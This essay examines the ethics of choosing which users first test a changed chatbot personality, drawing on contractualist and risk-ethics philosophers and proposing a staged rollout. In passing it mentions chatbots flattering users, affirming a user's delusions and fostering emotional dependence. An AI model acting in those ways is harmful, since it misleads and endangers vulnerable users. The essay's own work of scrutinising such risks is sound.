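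Random selection also spreads risk over time. Suppose a company with 500 million users makes five major changes a year and tries each on 100,000 people. If it draws a new sample each time, a user has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in one of the tests that year. If it keeps using the same 100,000 people, they bear the risk of all five changes.

But a random draw is fair only if the pool is fair. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Meta with software that decides how to respond to suspected bots on Instagram and Facebook, for example by blocking a request or showing a puzzle that is hard for bots. They write that their subjects were "necessarily chosen equitably" because a random number generator picked them. However, the pool included only accounts that other software had already labeled abusive. Those labels were right more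 than 90 percent of the time, so almost one subject in ten could have been an innocent person. The pool made sense for a test of anti-abuse software, but a company could also draw at random from free users only, and the randomness would not justify leaving subscribers out.

The Meta experiment also shows how harm to a small group can go unnoticed in a large sample. The new software cut abuse by 59 percent on Instagram and 4.5 percent on Facebook without hurting the researchers' measures of legitimate use. But Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that it could treat "power users" too harshly. These people use the site so heavily that they look like bots, and there are so few of them that mistreating them barely changes the averages.

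### Equal chances and unequal harm

Even when every user is equally likely to be chosen, some may be more likely to be hurt. Suppose that a company tests a warmer chatbot on 100,000 randomly chosen users, 100 of whom are vulnerable to it. If each vulnerable user has a 1 in 10 chance of serious harm and nobody else is at risk, the company should expect ten people to be seriously harmed. Since it doesn't know who is vulnerable, it could say that each user faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. It would be equally true that 100 users face a risk of 1 in 10 and the rest face none.

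In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is right if we could justify it to each person it affects. We compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them up, so sparing a million people a headache can't justify letting one person die. When the outcome is uncertain, contractualist philosophers disagree about whether a person's complaint is about the prospects she had beforehand (the "ex ante" view) or about what actually happens to somebody (the "ex post" view).

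Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them all the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralyzed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 0.1 percent chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed, so about 1,000 will die. Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know. Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

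Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts numbers on the choice. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, to each child. Each parent, caring only about their own child, would choose it. Whatever happened afterward, the doctors could tell every family that, as far as anyone knew, they had done what was best for its child. A company could defend a random test the same way if a friendlier chatbot is worth a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm to each user. That is far from obvious, since a friendlier tone is worth much less than the use of a leg.

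Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose the doctors lose the list of 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 can't help. The same children will die, but nobody can say who they are, so each child's risk is again 0.1 percent as far as anyone knows. The vaccine then becomes acceptable on the ex ante view.

His sharper example has 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either kill the one hostage in the weak box or leave the other 25 slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If we can see who is in the weak box, contractualists will save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so on the ex ante view we should let him kill the one hostage. This case is uncomfortably close to a random test that gives many people a friendlier chatbot and seriously harms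 a few whom nobody has identified.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, on which we discount a person's complaint by the objective risk to her, not by our uncertainty about who will be hurt. Each of the 100 vulnerable users would then presumably have a complaint based on a 1 in 10 risk, whatever the company knew.

These views differ less in practice than they seem to. Frick excuses ignorance when finding out would be unreasonably expensive. OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of crisis, so a company like it can identify at least some vulnerable users cheaply. On all of these views, it should look for them before drawing the sample.

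The ex post view, by contrast, seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*. If 100,000 users each face a 1 in 100,000 risk, there is a 63 percent chance that the test will hurt at least one of them. If each faces a 1 in 10,000 risk, harm to at least one is practically certain. On this view, one serious harm would then outweigh the benefit of a friendlier chatbot for everyone else. But the same reasoning would ground all aircraft, because debris will eventually hit somebody living under a flight path.

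Endörfer proposes compensating the people who are actually hurt. He imagines a farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling debris. If full compensation is $500,000 and the risk was one in a million, then from the ex ante standpoint it would be just as good to pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents and owe the farmer nothing more. Endörfer calls this callous. Anthropic's reset of usage limits in April 2026 somewhat resembled the 50-cent payment, because subscribers got the same reset however much they had lost. Giving every test user a free month would likewise not be enough for one who ended up in hospital.

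Another objection to the ex ante view is that it could justify forcing a few randomly selected people into painful medical experiments, since such a rule might improve everyone's prospects. Hardly anyone would accept that. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes Frick's answer that each step must be justifiable to each person at the time someone takes it. This test is useful for a staged release. If a chatbot starts affirming a user's delusions on the tenth day, the company can't justify leaving her on that version by saying it chose her fairly on the first day.

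Suikkanen thinks people can object to being put at risk as well as to being harmed. If someone points a gun at you in a game of Russian roulette and it doesn't fire, you still have a complaint. Users who are unharmed by a secret test also have a complaint, though it may be very small.

### Choosing volunteers

Consent addresses much of that complaint. Volunteers who understand the risk have decided it is worth taking, and because they know they are in a test, they know to report odd behavior. Microsoft's users in India had not agreed to the risk and did not know they were in a test.

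The usual objection to asking for consent is that it spoils the results. Wilson and colleagues argue that people might behave differently if they knew they were in a study, and that those who agree might not resemble those who refuse. The researchers also couldn't predict whom their software would flag, so they would have had to ask everyone on the network, or ask each person at the moment of blocking them. They relied instead on the terms of service and their employer's approval. They admit that nobody has rigorously tested whether consent distorts such studies.

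Grimmelmann rejected the same argument when people used it to defend Facebook. If the risk of bias could outweigh consent, he wrote, "informed consent would never be viable" (quoted in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*). Meta had a stronger reason than most for not asking permission, since asking spammers would have warned them. Testing whether a friendlier tone suits a chatbot's users doesn't require keeping the test secret from them.

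A company can also reduce the bias by asking for volunteers first, then randomly giving half of them the new version and half the old one. The comparison is fair because everyone in both groups agreed to take part and knows they are in a study. But the result may not apply to people who would have refused, and volunteers may guess which version they have, which could be easy if one is noticeably warmer. Anthropic could have tested Claude Code's shorter plans this way.

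A company testing a warmer personality should worry more about who volunteers, because the invitation itself may attract people who should not go first. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 150 people in a random 100,000. If such people were ten times as likely as others to sign up for a warmer chatbot, 100,000 volunteers would include about 1,480 of them.

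Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can rationally agree to the consequences of a new technology when nobody knows what it will do. According to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, he would still have companies tell people about the experiment and its known risks, let them stop when they like, and notify them when it ends.

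### Starting with those who make the change

In his 1969 essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people have no general duty to serve as subjects in medical experiments, except perhaps in an emergency that threatens all of society. He thought subjects should understand the research and share its purpose, as well as volunteer. He therefore proposed recruiting in a "descending order". Scientists should begin with themselves, then turn to the people who are best educated, most committed and freest to refuse. The poorer, less informed or more dependent people are, the more reluctant researchers should be to ask them. Sick people should come last, and only for research on their own disease.

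Jonas knew that this order reverses the convenient one, in which researchers start with whoever is easiest to recruit. For a chatbot, the company would begin with the team that trained the new personality, then other employees, then outside researchers and experienced users, and then the general public. People in crisis would come last, and only to test changes meant to help them.

The GPT-4o update is the best argument for this order. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone noticed something was off, while members of the public who tried the update liked it. People who know how a model acquires its tone are less easily charmed by it. They can also fix the problems they find, and they have a strong reason to do so if they have to use the model themselves.

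Still, employees miss a great deal, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code. They also probably include few people who talk only to a chatbot.

Employees may also find it hard to refuse, as Meyer noted, so they are less free than Jonas's order requires. Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, accepts Jonas's view that people have no duty to volunteer but argues that preferring committed recruits adds little to ordinary consent and may weaken its moral validity. This might happen in an AI company, where someone who has spent six months making a model warmer is not well placed to judge whether its warmth is dangerous.

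A company may ask even experts to take only so much risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman is competent to stop it, and he would then face a 90 percent risk of dying in an explosion just afterward. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person. Trying out a chatbot's new tone is far less dangerous for most employees, so this kind of unfairness is seldom a reason to spare them, though it would be a reason to spare an employee who had recently had a psychotic episode.

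### Choosing those who stand to gain

It seems fair that the people who take a risk should be the ones who benefit. Hansson starts from a similar idea, that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others unless something overrides that right. He then tests five conditions for overriding it, each meant to fix the one before. The chatbot examples in the table are not Hansson's.

| A company may expose someone to a risk if… | The difficulty | With a chatbot |
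| --- | --- | --- |
| the benefits to anyone outweigh it | One person can pay for another's gain, as when neighbors breathe a factory's fumes for the good of the national economy | Free users test what businesses will buy |
| the benefits to her outweigh it | It would forbid nearly everything, including other people's driving | Nobody could go first unless the test itself helped her |
| she shares the same risk with others, and the arrangement benefits her | It allows people to trade only like for like | Everyone takes a turn at testing the same kind of change |
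| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits her | One class could take nearly all the risk and gain only slightly | Free users always go first but are still better off than without a chatbot |
| the system is also equitable | Hansson leaves open exactly what this requires | The company shares out both the turns and the improvements fairly |

Hansson defends the last condition, as a preliminary proposal. Its advantage is that no single test has to benefit the people in it. Someone who gets an irritating version of a chatbot this spring may benefit because other users found a fault last autumn. But the company has to look at the pattern across all its tests, which means recording who went first for each change.

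On Hansson's view, a company also has to show why a particular person should be exposed to the risk. Showing that the risk is worth taking, which is enough in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, does not meet this requirement. Microsoft has never given such a reason for exposing the people in India who used Sydney first.

Choosing beneficiaries directly works better for a service such as Koko, where faster replies might help the same people who received the AI-assisted messages. With a warmer general chatbot, the people most likely to benefit may also be the most likely to be harmed. A lonely person might get more comfort from it than anyone else, but might also withdraw further from other people. The company runs the test because it doesn't know which will happen.

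### Choosing those best able to bear harm

The same harm can affect some people much more than others, depending on their health, savings and family. A random draw ignores these differences, whereas the Belmont Report recommends choosing adults before children and people with fewer burdens before people with more.

A company can't easily tell which users are robust. OpenAI's age-prediction system has mistaken many minors for adults, and age is much easier to guess than loneliness or debt. Whether someone pays is also a poor guide to robustness. To do better, the company would have to study users' private conversations more closely, which some users would consider harmful in itself.

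Testing only on robust people may also postpone harm instead of preventing it, as the history of antidepressants and teenagers suggests. Van de Poel later proposed a more flexible condition, under which experimenters may exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection, ensure that they particularly benefit from the technology, or combine these approaches. A company could therefore include people in crisis in a test of better crisis replies, with a clinician watching, but exclude them from a test of whether jokes make a chatbot more popular.

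How well people can bear a change also depends partly on what the company does. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who imagined their AI companion turning cold mourned less when they could return to the original. An easy way to return to the old version and a person to contact would help almost any first group bear the change.

### The first 100,000 users of a warmer personality

Suppose a company with 500 million weekly users has made its chatbot's default personality warmer. Offline tests show no increase in flattery, and the company is ready to release the new version to a first group of 100,000 users. The estimates below use OpenAI's published rates of distress.

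| Rule | The first 100,000 | The main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose at random | A draw from all users | In a given week, about 70 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 150 explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Choose volunteers | People who accept an offer of a warmer chatbot | Those most attached to it may be the most eager |
| Start with the makers | Employees, then researchers and experienced users | There are too few employees, and they are unlike most users |
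| Choose those who stand to gain | People who have already picked a friendly style in their settings | They may enjoy flattery too much to report it |
| Choose those best able to bear harm | Adults with no sign of distress and people to turn to | The test would miss the harms that matter most |

None of the five rules supports choosing people because they live far from headquarters, pay nothing or seldom complain. Four of the rules favor willing employees for the first few hundred places, because they are volunteers, they understand the change, they profit if it succeeds, and most of them are adults with a salary. The fifth, random selection, counts against them, but a few hundred people are too few to represent 500 million users anyway.

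The rules conflict more as the test group grows. To reach 100,000 people, the company has to go well beyond its staff, and then requiring consent favors the keenest users while a random draw favors typical ones. The conflict is hardest to resolve for lonely people. They stand to gain a good deal from a warmer chatbot but are badly placed to bear the harm, so the last two rules lead to opposite choices. I think protection should come first, because a lonely person who waits two months for a friendlier chatbot loses little, while one who becomes dependent on it may lose much more.

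No choice of 100,000 people will reveal every harm. Hansson distinguishes harms that investigators can trace to individual victims, harms that show up only in statistics, and harms too small to detect even statistically. Suppose the warmer version causes ten additional crises in a random 100,000 people. If crises of that kind are otherwise very rare, staff could find each case. But if they are cases of possible psychosis or mania on top of the usual 70, the company will probably never know, because the count varies by about eight from chance alone. At the same rate, a launch to all 500 million users would cause 50,000 such crises.

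Small increases in risk are hard to detect in medicine too. By Hansson's rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about 10 percent of the existing risk. For a disease that kills one person in ten, an additional death for every 100 people exposed could go unnoticed. Yet most proposals for a tolerable risk of death are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A company can't conclude that it has met such a standard because no one noticed harm during a test, whichever rule it used to choose the test users.

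### An order of stages

The company can use more than one rule by exposing several groups in turn and stopping between them. Van de Poel's earlier list of conditions for acceptable experiments with technology helps show what each stage needs. There must be no other way to learn the same thing, and the experimenters must be able to control the experiment. Subjects must give informed consent and be able to influence or stop the experiment. The hazards must be proportionate to the benefits, a democratically legitimate body must approve, vulnerable people must be protected, and the experiment must expand carefully. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* concluded in 2014 that many online companies met none of these conditions.

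One possible order for the first 100,000 people would be this.

| Stage | People | Who they are | Weeks | Reason to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | Employees using the exact public version, who can decline without their managers knowing | 1 | Specialists in tone think it flatters people |
| 2 | 4,000 | Adult volunteers with no sign of crisis, who can switch back | 2 | It praises bad ideas more often than the old version |
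| 3 | 500 | Adults who have recovered from a crisis and take part with a clinician | 3 | A clinician sees someone getting worse |
| 4 | 94,500 | Adults whom the company invites at random and who agree | 4 | Signs of crisis or dependence rise |

The first stage follows Jonas, and the second adds consent from outside the company while sparing those least able to bear harm. The third includes people closer to those at greatest risk, but gives them more protection than they would have after an ordinary launch. It comes before the large test because watching a few hundred people closely may reveal a problem that would be missed in a loosely monitored group of 94,500.

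The fourth stage combines a random draw with consent. The company invites users at random so that it doesn't attract only enthusiasts. The invitation can describe a test of "a different tone" instead of promising a warmer friend, as long as it states the known risks. If one person in five agrees, the company would need to send about 945,000 invitations to fill this group and another of the same size that keeps the old version. It can also compare those who agreed with those who refused, to see how unusual its volunteers are.

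If 0.07 percent of people in each group still showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of about 55 percent. Screening people for signs of crisis would lower the starting rate and make the test less sensitive. The company could therefore rule out a doubling with some confidence, but not a 10 percent rise. It would have to keep measuring as it released the new version to everyone else in random order. Users would get notice and be able to return to the old version. Teenagers would get the new version later, with a deadline to keep the delay from becoming indefinite.

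Hansson's condition applies to the arrangement as a whole. Participants should get the finished version on terms at least as good as anyone else's, and the company should not invite the same people to the next test unless they ask. If Endörfer is right, the company should also set money aside before the test for anyone it seriously hurts. Proving that a chatbot caused a breakdown is difficult, so the company would need to accept a fairly low standard of proof and would sometimes pay people it had not harmed.

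Van de Poel's requirement that a democratically legitimate body give approval is the hardest to meet, since no such body reviews chatbot personalities. An outside panel like the one Grimmelmann and Henry proposed would be a partial substitute. It could at least read the complaints and ask the company why it had chosen these people.

A company might object that the four stages are too slow, since they take ten weeks, about the average interval between OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. That seems bearable for a new default personality, but it would be absurd for a change in how a chatbot formats its lists. Companies would have to decide which changes need all four stages, and they would be tempted to classify a new personality as a matter of style. Delay also harms people if the old version is the more dangerous one. When a company has good evidence of that, as OpenAI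 had about its August 2025 model by that October, it should shorten the early stages and spend the time saved on monitoring after the launch.
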